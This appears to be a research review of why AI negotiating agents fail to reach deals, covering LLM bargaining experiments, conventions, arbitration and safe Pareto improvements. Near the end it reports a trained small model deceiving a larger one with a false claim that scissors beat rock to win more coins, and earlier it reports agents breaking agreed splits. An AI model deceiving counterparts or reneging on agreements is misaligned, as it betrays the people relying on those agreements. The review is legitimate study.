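Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, studied a game that resembles the Nash demand game with a conversation beforehand. Two agents share a limited stock of resources such as wood and stone, and each has private projects that need a particular mix. Each agent can send up to five messages before both choose simultaneously what to take. If their combined take of any resource exceeds the supply, both get nothing for that round. Each game lasts four rounds. The three models in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, could each find the best joint plan when working alone with full information.

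Pairs took too much in 15.7% of 2,880 rounds. The rate was 6.9% when both agents could carry out their best plans together, and 24.7% when the best joint total was only half of what the two could have earned if each had the whole stock to itself. Opposed interests therefore seem to cause many of these failures, although a tighter stock also leaves less room for mistakes.

Talking prevented most clashes, even when interests were opposed. The table gives the share of rounds in which two copies of a model took too much.

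| Projects | Without talk | With talk |
|---|---|---|
| Fully compatible | 39% | 9% |
| Strongly opposed | 78% | 31% |

Some clashes remained even after the agents talked. Yao and colleagues used a language model to label the transcripts, and it identified an abandoned agreement in 41.7% of the rounds in which the agents took too much. Its labels matched those of human readers only moderately well. In some cases, an agent proposed a split and then made a new plan from scratch, as if it had forgotten its own proposal. In others, an agent agreed on a plan with its partner and then took more because it had noticed a more profitable project.

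If two agents' claims clash, neither gets anything. An agent therefore gains by taking more than agreed only if its partner takes less than agreed or the plan left something over. An agent that causes a clash this way has misjudged its partner, miscounted the stock or lost track of the agreement, even though it looks like it is cheating. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to separate such breakdowns from rational defection.

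There is little sign that both agents in a pair refused to give way. After a clash, pairs repeated exactly the same choices only 0.6% of the time, and the next round brought a reward 83% of the time. Two agents determined to hold out would both have repeated their demands, though one agent could have held firm while the other gave way.

Copies of the same model clashed more than mixed pairs. When projects were strongly opposed, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 took too much in 30% of rounds and two copies of GPT-5 mini in 23%, but a mixed pair did so in 11%. Yao and colleagues suggest that differences in behaviour help agents coordinate when their goals conflict. Copies of the same model had a similar problem in Battle of the Sexes.

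Agents can also reach a deal and still waste part of the surplus. In 12.5% of rounds, both agents took identical amounts of a shared resource, and nearly half of those rounds had a suboptimal outcome. Yao and colleagues interpret these even splits as a shortcut that agents take instead of finding out who needs what. In Albayaydh and Zhao's game, an even split of both goods is worth 300 points in total, while giving each agent the good it values more is worth 400. When the Llama agents reached a deal in free conversation, they averaged about 75% of the maximum, the same as even splits would bring.

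### Revealing hidden information

Zhang and colleagues measured how much private information reduced agents' earnings by rerunning the same negotiations with some of it revealed. In one version, the agent saw the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the program's hidden traits. In another, it saw the traits themselves, including the price limit. They also computed a near-optimal strategy for their simulation. For each model, the table shows how far each step closed the gap between its ordinary earnings and that strategy's earnings.

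| Model | Seeing the probabilities | Then seeing the traits | Gap that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

The figure for Claude Opus 4.7 is negative because, once it knew the traits, it did better than the computed strategy, which is only approximate. For the Claude models and Grok, ignorance of the other side explains most or all of the gap. But these models missed fewer than 2% of worthwhile deals even without that knowledge, so ignorance mainly led to worse prices. GPT-4o-mini gained little even when it knew the program's limit, so private information was probably not why it missed nearly half of its deals.

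All 13 models kept less of the surplus when the program's messages gave honest clues to its stance. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages led the models to concede too much and that pressure disrupted their bargaining. The leading models' beliefs about the program also did not become more accurate over ten rounds.

Yao and colleagues ran a similar test with GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash in which both agents saw all the projects before they talked. The agents took too much in 8.1% of rounds, down from 12.3%, so hidden projects probably accounted for about a third of this pair's clashes. Wasteful even splits fell from 5.0% to 1.7% of rounds. But the agents abandoned agreements almost as often as before, in 13.8% of rounds, down from 14.8%, which fits the view that those failures come from poor follow-through.

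### Holding out for a larger share

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the models by bargaining style, based on how their offers changed, how often they were the ones to close a deal, and how much they earned. Some styles start high and then hold or concede, and one stays in the middle. The others are the "accepter" and the "refuser". Each model kept the same style against every version of the program. These labels describe how a model bargains but not why, since a refuser may be holding out for a larger share or may fail to recognise a good offer.

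GLM-5.1 more plausibly held out for better terms. It missed 4.9% of worthwhile deals but kept the largest share of the surplus when it agreed, and its total earnings were close to the highest. A selfish bargainer could sensibly accept some missed deals in return for larger shares. But Claude Opus 4.6 earned slightly more in total while missing only 0.7% of worthwhile deals, so high earnings did not require many failures.

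In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five models from 2025 bargain with each other in 15,000 negotiations over ordinary products. Each side had a private limit, and in a third of the negotiations no deal was possible. The most successful model had both the largest share of the surplus and the highest deal rate. As a seller, it opened far above its cost and then conceded in measured steps. The model that conceded most readily had the lowest share and the lowest deal rate as a buyer. A pattern among only five models isn't proof, but it is evidence against the idea that firm bargainers must reach fewer deals.

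Instructions can make agents more or less demanding without changing the underlying model. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini and played about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a lease and a job. Agents with warmer instructions made deals more often but got less out of each deal. Agents with more dominant instructions got more out of the deals they made, and dominance had no significant effect on how often they reached a deal.

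The result for warmth could mean that warm agents avoid impasses by accepting worse terms, as the hold-out explanation predicts. The result for dominance does not fit that explanation, which implies that dominant agents should fail more often. In Project Deal, Anthropic also found that aggressive instructions did not significantly affect the chance of a sale. Vaccaro and colleagues report how often agents made deals but not why the other talks ended. Failures were common, since even one of the most reliable agents closed only 81% of its negotiations. But the competition ran entirely on GPT-4o-mini, so it is weak evidence about the failure rates of newer models.

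### Which causes the data can separate

The table shows whether each team's data can isolate a given cause of failed talks. Designs in which a worthwhile deal always existed count as "Yes" in the first column.

| | No beneficial deal | Error or confusion | Private information | Hold-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | yes | partly | yes | partly |
| Yao and colleagues | yes | partly | yes | no |
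| Bergemann and colleagues | yes | partly | no | partly |
| Liang and Xu | yes | partly | only for delay | no |
| Albayaydh and Zhao | yes | yes | no | no |
| de Avila-Armenta and colleagues | no | for language models | no | no |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | no | no | no | no |
| Anthropic | no | no | no | no |

Hold-out is the hardest cause to isolate. None of these experiments makes every deal worth the same to both agents while leaving the rest of the game unchanged, or lets one agent revise its demand while the other agent's demand stays fixed. Yao and colleagues come closest by comparing compatible projects with opposed ones, but this also changes how hard it is to fit the two plans together.

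### Stronger models close more deals but take longer

Hammond and colleagues forecast that bargaining failures may persist as AI systems become more capable. Liang and Xu partly tested this by comparing weaker and stronger models under the same rules. In their experiment, a seller makes goods for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells them for $60. Only the buyer knows whether average demand is 80 units or 40. The two have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment, and each round of delay reduces the value of the deal. The last row of the table shows what perfectly rational agents would do with the same information.

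| | Talks that failed | Average rounds | Surplus captured | After the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest tier | 3.2% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |
| Middle tier | 0.1% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
| Strongest tier | 0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Rational benchmark | 0% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% |

Nearly all of the 24 failures involved the weakest models. The strongest models from different developers reached a deal in all 1,440 of their negotiations with each other. If the forecast is about impasses, these results are evidence against it.

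The strongest models negotiated for the most rounds and, after discounting for delay, did no better than the weakest. Delay that reduces payoffs also counts as conflict under Hammond and colleagues' broad definition. It is unclear how much such delay matters in practice, because a round between AI agents takes seconds and Liang and Xu treat their discounting as a stress test.

Private information explains only a little of the delay, since rational agents facing the same uncertainty would average 1.25 rounds. Liang and Xu think the models search for a good contract by trial and error. Sellers who moved first tended to propose about 60 units, halfway between the two demand levels, when a cleverer offer would have led the buyer to reveal the true one. But some of the delay looks like hold-out. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5 mini, the talks lasted 2.46 rounds on average and the seller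 earned $931. When they swapped roles, the talks lasted 2.03 rounds and the seller earned $680.

The low impasse rate may also depend on the rules. Both sides knew that a profitable contract existed, so an agent that refused an offer risked little more than a round of delay. In TERMS-Bench, the program is designed to move towards its limit and walks away only from offers beyond it, so an agent can be tough at little risk. Agents cannot bind themselves to a demand in either experiment. The weakest models' failures may also have been largely errors, and Hammond and colleagues' forecast is compatible with better models making fewer errors.

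Training could make agents hold out for better terms again. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small open models, first on examples of successful bargaining and then by trial and error against a stronger model. After training on the examples, the small models captured roughly twice the share of the surplus but made fewer deals. Trial and error restored the deal rate but lost part of the gain in share. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this trade-off to the reward, which did not distinguish a sensible refusal from a bad acceptance. A developer who rewarded an agent mainly for its share of each deal could therefore end up with a more capable negotiator that reaches fewer deals.

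## Remedies suggested by each reading

If two agents each demanded 60 of 100 units because they misjudged each other, they need something that leads them to expect the same split. A convention, a bargaining rule agreed in advance or a coin flip that both can see would do this without changing what either agent wants. If they were holding out for larger shares, they need rules under which holding out no longer benefits them.

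### Conventions

*The Economics of Convention* (Young 1996) defines a convention, such as driving on the right, as an equilibrium that everyone expects when several are possible. If sellers in a market customarily get 60% of the surplus, a buyer does best to ask for 40%. A convention therefore removes mismatched expectations, even if the buyer resents the split.

Young and Burke (2000), in *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, studied Illinois farm contracts in which landowner and tenant each take a fixed share of the harvest. Over 98% of these contracts used one of three splits: half and half, two fifths to three fifths, or one third to two thirds. Half and half was customary in the north, while tenants in the south usually got the larger share. In one northern county the best farms were almost twice as productive as the worst, yet nearly all of them split the harvest equally.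 Custom seems to have spared these parties an argument over shares, but the data cover only signed contracts, so they can't show how many impasses custom prevented.

In *The Evolution of Social Norms*, Young (2015) describes an experiment by the economist Edoardo Gallo in which groups developed such customs from scratch. Groups of six buyers played a demand game against a programmed seller over 17 units, which cannot be split equally in whole numbers. Before each round, buyers saw some of the seller's recent demands. In 11 of 13 groups, at least five buyers settled on the same demand for four rounds or more, after 33 rounds on average. Those demands ranged from 9 to 14 units, so groups with the same rules learned different conventions. The program mostly gave its best reply to the buyers' past demands and never held out strategically, which probably made agreement easier.

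### Populations that learn to split equally, or don't

Young (1993) introduced an evolutionary model of bargaining in which players learn from past demands. *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) simulates a version in which players meet at random and demand 30, 50 or 70% of a pie. Each player remembers its last few opponents' demands and usually makes the demand that would earn the most against them on average, but occasionally chooses at random.

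Once everyone remembers only demands of 50, everyone keeps asking for 50. A player would drop to 30 only if more than 40% of its remembered opponents had asked for 70, and would rise to 70 only if more than five sevenths had asked for 30. A few random demands rarely reach either share. If errors are rare and memories are long enough, the population eventually spends most of its time at or near equal splitting. Young (1998) finds more generally in *Conventional Contracts* that this kind of learning tends to favour efficient contracts with fairly even payoffs.

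But a population can get stuck before it reaches an equal split. Suppose everyone remembers only demands of 30 and 70. Asking for 50 is never the best choice, because any opponent who leaves at least 50 also leaves 70. Players ask for 70 if fewer than four sevenths of their remembered opponents did so, and ask for 30 otherwise. Two players sometimes both ask for 70 and get nothing, or both ask for 30 and leave 40 unclaimed. In one simulation this state lasted more than a billion periods, and players averaged about a quarter of the pie, half of what they would have received from equal splits.

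The philosopher Brian Skyrms studied a similar trap in populations where successful strategies spread. Suppose half the players demand a third of the pie and half demand two thirds. Those who ask for a third always get it, and those who ask for two thirds get it half the time, so both groups average a third. A newcomer who asks for half also succeeds half the time but averages only a quarter, so equal splitting can't spread from a few individuals. But if everyone already asks for half, no rare alternative does better.

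People may have to leave such a trap together. Young cites the Chinese campaign against foot binding, which succeeded after repeated bans had failed. Families pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet, so no family had to risk its daughter's marriage prospects alone.

A visible difference between players can also end the clashes. In Axtell and colleagues' model, players may learn that blue-eyed players ask for 70 and brown-eyed players for 30. The two groups then waste nothing when they meet, but the split is arbitrary and can stay unequal for a very long time.

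### A coin that both can see

In the Battle of the Sexes with payoffs of 3 and 2, heads favours A and tails favours B. If both call whatever a public fair coin shows, each averages 2.5, compared with 1.2 in the mixed equilibrium. Nobody has to enforce the result, because if the coin shows heads and B expects A to call heads, B gets 2 by following and 0 by refusing. This is a *correlated equilibrium*, which, as Sinishaw and colleagues note, can bring higher joint payoffs than independent randomising. But the players could ignore the coin, so they need a shared expectation that both will follow it.

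AI agents should probably get the coin flip from an outside source. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) asked six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, to choose between two letters with stated probabilities. None did so reliably unaided, even with a record of its earlier choices, but they came close to the stated odds with an external random-number tool. Giving each agent its own tool would not be enough here, because two independent fair coins disagree half the time. Both agents have to see the same draw, in which case neither needs to randomise.

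Two players could also readily agree to toss a coin and then fail to agree on its odds. If heads comes up with probability *h*, A averages 2 + *h* and B averages 3 − *h*, so any change in the odds that helps A hurts B equally. Even odds are the obvious choice in this symmetric game. In the asymmetric concert game, the utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash rules each give different odds.

### Agreeing on a rule beforehand

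If two parties both adopt the Nash rule, or both adopt the egalitarian rule, they can no longer clash over which standard of fairness to follow. Norm-adaptive agents, which accept several rules, need less agreement in advance, but rigid opponents can exploit them.

*Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, written by Torges for the Center on Long-Term Risk, examines such agreements among AI developers. Torges objects that any bargaining rule favours one side, so the parties must bargain over which rule to use, then over how to choose it, and so on "all the way down". More intelligent AI systems would not necessarily escape this regress, and their training may already have fixed which rules they will accept.

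The parties may be able to agree before they know which side a rule favours. Suppose rule X will give one developer's system 60 units and the other's 40, while rule Y will do the reverse. If neither developer knows which system each rule will favour, both rules have an expected value of 50 to each developer, and failing to agree is worth nothing. They face a pure coordination game, which they can solve by talking. Torges argues that today's developers are in something like this position, because they know less than their future systems will. They may not know where the Pareto frontier lies, so they have less reason to hold out for a particular point on it.

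This works only while developers don't know which option will favour their own systems. A developer who is 90% sure that X will favour its system values X at 58 and Y at 42. If its rival has the opposite expectation, the two again face a Battle of the Sexes, although with less at stake than under certainty. So the reply gives developers a reason to negotiate early, but it does not refute the objection in general.

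Torges does not expect developers to agree on a common rule by default. If one developer is clearly ahead, others can adapt to the rule it has chosen. In a close race, each may commit to a rule before seeing the other's choice. If they release new versions repeatedly, each may tolerate some failures now in the hope that the other will switch later. Once they agree, they need little enforcement, because a developer that departs from the common rule risks impasses for its own system.

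Developers probably can't write a bargaining rule directly into a neural network. Torges suggests that they could instead agree on training rewards, training environments or instructions for the people who approve an agent's bargaining behaviour. Developers could also run joint tournaments to discover clashes before deployment. Requiring each new system to pass tests against existing ones would push later developers to adapt to the first, but might encourage everyone to rush. A single jointly built system would avoid bargaining between systems, though its developers would still have to bargain over its goals.

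### Drawing out private information

Bargainers with hidden limits reach impasses because each can gain by misstating its limit. Some rules remove that gain. Under one such rule, a buyer reports a value and a seller reports a cost to an agency, and they trade whenever the value exceeds the cost. The buyer pays the reported cost, and the seller receives the reported value. If the cost is $40 and the value is $60, the buyer pays $40 and the seller receives $60.

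Neither side's report affects its own price. A seller who claimed a cost of $50 would still receive $60 from this trade, but would miss a worthwhile sale if the buyer's value were $45. Both sides therefore do best to tell the truth, and every worthwhile trade takes place. However, the agency has to add $20. If costs and values are spread evenly from $0 to $100, the agency pays $16.67 per pair on average, equal to the entire surplus. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implies that no rule can secure every worthwhile trade in this setting without outside money.

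A fixed price of $50 also gives nobody a reason to lie and needs no subsidy, but only half of the worthwhile trades go through. The parties capture 75% of the surplus, compared with about 84% in the equilibrium where they split the difference between their stated prices. None of these rules would help the two agents with 100 units, because they have no limits to hide.

### Side payments, costs for delay and limits on commitment

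Side payments help when the parties can divide the surplus in only a few fixed ways. In the Battle of the Sexes with payoffs of 3 and 2, the players could settle on heads and have A pay B 0.5, leaving each with 2.5. In the war of attrition between two states that can split 100 units a year only 60–40 or 40–60, a payment of 10 a year from the favoured state would remove the reason to hold out. The parties still have to agree on the payment. Side payments add nothing where the parties can already divide the surplus freely, as in the demand game. Torges notes that forums such as standards bodies can also bundle issues, which lets each side concede where it cares less.

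Fines for delay make waiting less attractive, but they may not leave bargainers better off. In the war of attrition with a 10% discount rate, each state concedes at a rate of 40/200, or 20% a year, and the standoff lasts 2.5 years on average. If each state pays a fine of 20 for every year without a deal, the rate rises to 60/200, or 30% a year, and the average falls to about 1.7 years. Each state's expected payoff is still what it would get by conceding at once, 40 units a year. The fines cancel out the gain from a shorter standoff, although whoever collects them benefits.

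For such a charge to work, bargainers must also respond to it. In Liang and Xu's supply negotiations, delay was costly, but the strongest models still took more rounds than the weakest.

Limiting binding commitments prevents both sides from binding themselves to incompatible demands. A court could refuse to enforce a buyer's bet that he will not pay more than a certain price, or a company could keep the power to revise its agent's instructions during talks. If two agents can each try to commit to demanding 90 of 100 units, with an even chance of success, both try and lose a quarter of the surplus on average. Banning binding demands would prevent that loss and give each agent 50.

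### Arbitration

Arbitration changes what happens if talks fail. Instead of leaving the parties with nothing, an arbiter imposes a split. If the arbiter splits the difference between demands of *x*₁ and *x*₂, player 1 gets

(*x*₁ + 100 − *x*₂)/2.

Player 1 gains half a unit for each extra unit it demands, whatever player 2 does. Both players therefore demand 100, and each gets 50. This is the chilling effect known from labour disputes.

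In *final-offer arbitration*, which American baseball uses for some salary disputes, the arbiter must choose one of the two final offers unchanged, so an extreme offer is more likely to lose. Suppose the arbiter's idea of a fair share for player 1 is equally likely to be anything from 30 to 70, and the arbiter picks whichever offer is closer. In equilibrium each player demands 70. If player 1 asked for 71 instead, it would get slightly more if its offer were chosen, but the chance of that would fall from 50% to 48.75%, leaving it slightly worse off on average. If the range were 45 to 55, each player would demand 55.

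Final-offer arbitration moderates demands, especially when the arbiter is predictable, but it does not make them compatible. If each player demands 70 of the 100 units, the arbiter will give one of them 70 and the other 30. A player who dislikes risk would rather settle for 50 than take an even chance of either. Self-serving optimism can still prevent a settlement. If both players think they have a 75% chance of winning, each expects an average of 60 from the arbiter, and no split satisfies both. The arbiter's decision would still divide all 100 units, but the players must first agree on an arbiter, and they may disagree about that for the same reason they disagreed about the split.

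### Scaling demands down instead of voiding them

A simpler rule change needs no arbiter. If demands exceed the total, scale both down in proportion. Player 1 then gets

100*x*₁ / max(100, *x*₁ + *x*₂).

If both players demand 60, each now gets 50, and impasse is impossible. But each player does best to demand all 100, whatever the other demands. Against a demand of 30, for example, demanding 70 brings 70, while demanding 100 brings about 77. Both players therefore demand 100, and each gets 50.

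Splitting equally wastes nothing when every unit is worth the same to both players, but it is wasteful when they value things differently. If an item is worth 10 to A and 1 to B, giving it to A creates 10 units of value, while splitting it equally creates only 5.5. When both players demand everything, the item never goes entirely to the player who values it more.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used this rule in a repeated game about splitting hats, books and balls. Each kind of item was worth 1 or 10 to each agent, both agents knew all the values, and at least one kind was worth more to one agent than to the other. Their combined payoff is highest when each takes the items it values more than the other does. When the researchers trained several small open models by ordinary trial and error, rewarding each for its own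 payoff, the models learned to ask for everything.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a method called Advantage Alignment. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turns out than expected. Ordinary training reinforces an action according to the agent's own advantage, *A*₁. At round *t*, Advantage Alignment uses

*A*₁(*t*) + βγ*A*₂(*t*) × Σ γ^(*t*−*k*) *A*₁(*k*), summed over earlier rounds *k*.

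Here *A*₂ is the other agent's advantage, β sets the strength of the added term, and γ gives recent rounds more weight. Training also reinforces actions that help the agent's partner if the agent has been doing well, and discourages them if it has been doing badly. The result resembles tit-for-tat. The table gives average payoffs per round. A "greedy" agent always asks for everything, and a "generous" agent always follows the best joint plan.

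| First agent and second agent | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| Advantage Alignment and itself | 109.8 | 109.8 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 82.0 | 86.5 |
| Generous and greedy | 68.3 | 141.7 |

The trained agents reached about 86% of the best possible joint payoff, compared with roughly 65% for two greedy agents, and greedy opponents could barely exploit them. The rule had already made impasse impossible, so the improvement came from giving items to the agent that valued them more. However, two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and the method needs access to both agents' rewards during training. It also failed on a second model, Olmo3 7B, when Piche and colleagues tried it in a related game without adjusting their settings.

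### When the remedy does not fit the cause

A developer who sees many impasses could make its agent more yielding, but this may lower the agent's average gain. Suppose the agent gets 50 of 100 units when it makes a deal but fails 10% of the time, for an average of 45. A version that always settles for 40 never fails, but averages 5 units less. The change raises the average only if the original agent fails more than 20% of the time, and even then only if opponents do not learn to ask for more than 60. Torges considers the extreme case of an agent that accepts any proposed deal. It would never cause an impasse, but developers would probably reject it because it is easy to exploit.

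The generous agent in the splitting game had this problem. Against a greedy opponent, it got 68.3 per round, when it could have had 82.5 by being greedy too. Its generosity raised the pair's total from 165 to 210, but the greedy agent's payoff rose by more than the total did. An outsider who cares only about the total might welcome a generous agent, but the agent's principal would not.

Limiting commitments can also backfire. If two agents would each accept 40 but don't know which of them should, one can settle the question by making a binding announcement. A ban on commitments would prevent this as well as double commitments.

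Open talk can prevent a coordination failure, but it also gives a hard bargainer a way to use commitments. A commitment to take no less than 90 puts pressure on an opponent only if the opponent hears of it before choosing, when the best reply is to ask for 10. If both sides announce such commitments at once, they get nothing, even if they would have split the money equally without talking.

Agents can also use talk to deceive. In another game by Piche and colleagues, two agents exchange messages and then divide coins, and a rock-paper-scissors hand determines which of them values the coins more. The researchers trained a small Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. The small model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more of the coins, and the larger model went along with this. When the researchers trained a new agent against a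 fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate because its opponent responded to greedy play by playing greedily too.

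## Agreements that soften failure without settling the split

Suppose two states claim the same territory, worth 100 units. If talks fail, they go to war. The first state has a 70% chance of winning the territory, and each side loses 20 units in the fighting, so war leaves them with 50 and 10 on average. If they agree beforehand to replace the war with a lottery at the same odds, the averages rise to 70 and 30. They still haven't agreed how to divide the territory, and each can demand whatever it would have demanded before.

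DiGiovanni and colleagues give a lottery of this kind as an example of a *safe Pareto improvement*, an idea that Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. Such an improvement changes how players settle a game and leaves each of them at least as well off no matter how the original game would have gone. The states gain whether they would have fought because they misjudged each other or because both were holding out for more, so they can adopt the lottery without deciding which explanation is right.

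However, bargainers may take more risks when they have less to lose if bargaining fails. The prospect of losing 20 units in a war might have kept both states' demands down, and the lottery removes that prospect.

### A token game for Chicken

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, deal with this problem by changing the other payoffs too. One of their examples is a version of Chicken in which player 2 has an extra option:

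| | Dare | Swerve | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Conceding always gives player 2 less than swerving, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that player 2 never concedes, which leaves ordinary Chicken. Suppose each player is 95% sure that the other will swerve. Each then values daring at 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 9 = 4.3. No fixed agreement can give both players that much, because their payoffs never total more than 8.

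They can play a *token game* instead. Each writes "Dare" or "Swerve" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. The words do nothing by themselves, but the players have bound themselves to follow them with actions and payments that produce these payoffs:

| | Token Dare | Token Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Token Dare** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **Token Swerve** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff *v* is now 0.5*v* + 2.5, halfway between its old value and 5. A clash gives −2 instead of −9, and a player who gives way to a daring opponent gets 3 instead of 1. Nobody gets less than before in any cell. The two optimists now value daring at 0.5 × 4.3 + 2.5 = 4.65, so both prefer the token game.

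The extra value comes from the option that player 2 would never have chosen. If player 1 writes "Dare" and player 2 writes "Swerve", player 2 concedes, and player 1 receives 8 and pays 3 of it to player 2. If both write "Swerve", player 2 concedes and receives 4. If both write "Dare", they follow a random draw in which both dare with probability 5/12 and both swerve with probability 7/12, for an average payoff of −2 each.

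Softening the clash alone would have made both players worse off. In the mixed equilibrium of the original game, each player dares one time in six. If the payoff from a clash rose from −9 to −2 and nothing else changed, each would dare 40% of the time. Clashes would rise from about 3% of plays to 16%, and the average payoff would fall from 2.67 to 2.2. The token game halves every difference between a player's payoffs, so each player still dares one time in six, and the average payoff rises to 3.83.

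Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore assume that players will choose as they would have in the original game. This is reasonable for agents that care only about the listed payoffs. It is less certain for people playing for money, because the gap between the winner and the loser shrinks from 4 to 2, and such gaps can affect people's choices. But Parravano and Poulsen found that larger prizes made no difference to coordination when payoffs were unequal, which mildly supports the assumption.

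### What the players must commit to

Both players have to commit to the whole scheme before either sees the other's token. Player 2 must then make a move that brings it nothing and rely on player 1 to pay. After two "Dares", both must obey a draw that may tell them to crash. The promise to obey the draw is the hardest to believe, because by then both would rather swerve. If they expected not to have to obey it, daring would be less risky and the token game would no longer match the original.

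An outsider can check afterwards whether the players kept their promises. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) therefore argue in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* that courts or the fear of a bad reputation could enforce the promises. The random draw can come from a public source.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's original scheme is harder to verify. Principals agree to give their representatives goals that differ from their own, and each side must be able to confirm that the other's representative acts on those goals. This requires a close look at how the representative makes decisions, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld think is not feasible when the decisions take place in people's minds.

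### Why the demand game leaves no room

The token game for Chicken works because conceding creates a total of 8, while the players would get at most 6 between them by default. In a similar example from the 2025 paper, two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened. Their total payoff is highest if both claim the whole seaway and only one sends its navy, but each country does better by claiming only the disputed part. A token game can use outcomes that self-interested players would never reach without it.

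The demand game has no such reserve. The splits 60–40 and 40–60 both use the full 100 units, so any gain for one player would come from the other. A token game that harms nobody must therefore leave a payoff of 60 at 60 and a payoff of 40 at 40. To preserve the players' incentives, it must also turn each payoff *v* into *mv* + *b*, with the same *m* and *b* throughout for a given player. But

60*m* + *b* = 60 and 40*m* + *b* = 40

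have only one solution, *m* = 1 and *b* = 0. Every payoff stays as it was, including the zero that each player gets after a clash.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove this for two-player games in general. The players first rule out any action that is always worse than another. If two or more efficient outcomes with different payoffs remain, no such improvement exists. In the demand game over 100 whole units, all 101 efficient splits remain. No demand is always worse than another, because a player facing a demand of 100 gets nothing whatever they demand.

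The theorem applies even if the players can promise to destroy part of their own payoffs, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld call money burning. Money burning helps in some other games, where the required payoffs could not otherwise be produced exactly. But if a two-player game has no improvement without money burning, at most one player can gain with it.

The theorem rules out only changes that preserve the players' incentives in this exact way. Scaling down excessive demands changes those incentives, so the theorem does not cover it.

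### Payments and outside bettors

If players can pay each other, they can sometimes improve on games in which they would not have ruled out any action. Suppose that in Chicken the winner gets 6 if it is player 1 and 5 if it is player 2, and the loser gets 1 either way. If player 2 wins the token game, the players can carry out player 1's victory instead and have player 1 pay 4 to player 2. Player 2 still gets 5, while player 1 gets 2 instead of 1. With similar changes to the other outcomes, player 1 gains in every outcome except its own victory, and player 2's payoffs stay the same.

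Payments do not help in divide-the-dollar because every full split has the same total, so the players cannot jointly gain by switching from one full split to another.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's other proposal does work there. The players promise always to collect the full amount, keep only what the original game would have given them, and pass the rest to an outside bettor who has bought the right to it in advance. When two agents can demand only 40 or 60 and unclaimed money is lost, they waste 20 of the 100 units on average in the mixed equilibrium. A bettor who knows the agents' odds could pay 20 for the right to whatever is left over. If the agents share the price equally, each gets 10 more in every outcome:

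| Demands | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs after the sale |
|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |
| 60 and 40 | 60, 40 | 70, 50 |
| 40 and 40 | 40, 40 | 50, 50 |

Adding 10 to each agent's payoff in every outcome leaves their incentives unchanged, so they clash as often as before. But after a clash, the 100 units now go to the bettor instead of being lost. Each agent's average payoff rises from 40 to 50, so together they expect to receive the whole surplus.

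The bettor profits from clashes, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that it can't influence play. The agents also must not make other commitments before the sale, because they could raise the price by promising to bargain badly. They must not learn the price until they have played, because they might infer from a high price that the bettor expects a clash. After a clash, they have to hand over 100 units that they could easily have shared.

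If nobody will assign odds to the outcome, two separate pairs of bargainers could swap their leftovers. If there is a bettor, the agents must still divide the price the bettor pays. In this example, they play a divide-the-dollar game over 20 units, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume an equal split.

### How often an improvement exists

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also looked for safe Pareto improvements in 350,000 random two-player games with three to nine options per player. They drew every payoff independently from the range 0 to 1. The last column gives the share of all games in which an improvement existed but could benefit only one player.

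| What the players can commit to | An improvement exists | Only one player can gain |
|---|---|---|
| One agreed outcome | 7.5% | 0% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Token game with money burning | 10.6% | 2.6% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 33.0% |
| New goals for representatives | 6.4% | 0% |
| New goals with payments | 12.1% | 0% |

Payments make improvements about five times as common, but in 71% of the games where they make an improvement possible, one of the players gains nothing. That player has no reason to refuse, but also no reason to make any effort.

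The figures don't reliably show how often the method would help real bargainers. Random payoffs rarely produce many efficient splits that the players rank in opposite orders, but bargaining often does. Divide-the-dollar, for example, would count as a failure in every row of the table.

### Programs that renegotiate

In the Scheduling Game, two principals miss their meeting because each sends a program that insists on its own favourite slot. DiGiovanni and colleagues let such programs read each other's code and renegotiate. A *renegotiating program* facing another of its kind works as follows:

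1. It works out what the two sides' default programs would do against each other.
2. If the result is inefficient, it lists other outcomes it would accept, none of them worse for either side.
3. If the two lists overlap, both programs carry out one of the best outcomes in the overlap.
4. If the lists do not overlap, both programs follow their defaults.

Because the programs exchange lists, they do not have to make the same proposal. The first principal's program might list the first slot and everything that is no better than it for either side. The second principal's program might do the same for the second slot. The third slot, worth 1 to each principal, is on both lists, so the principals meet then and each gets 1 instead of nothing.

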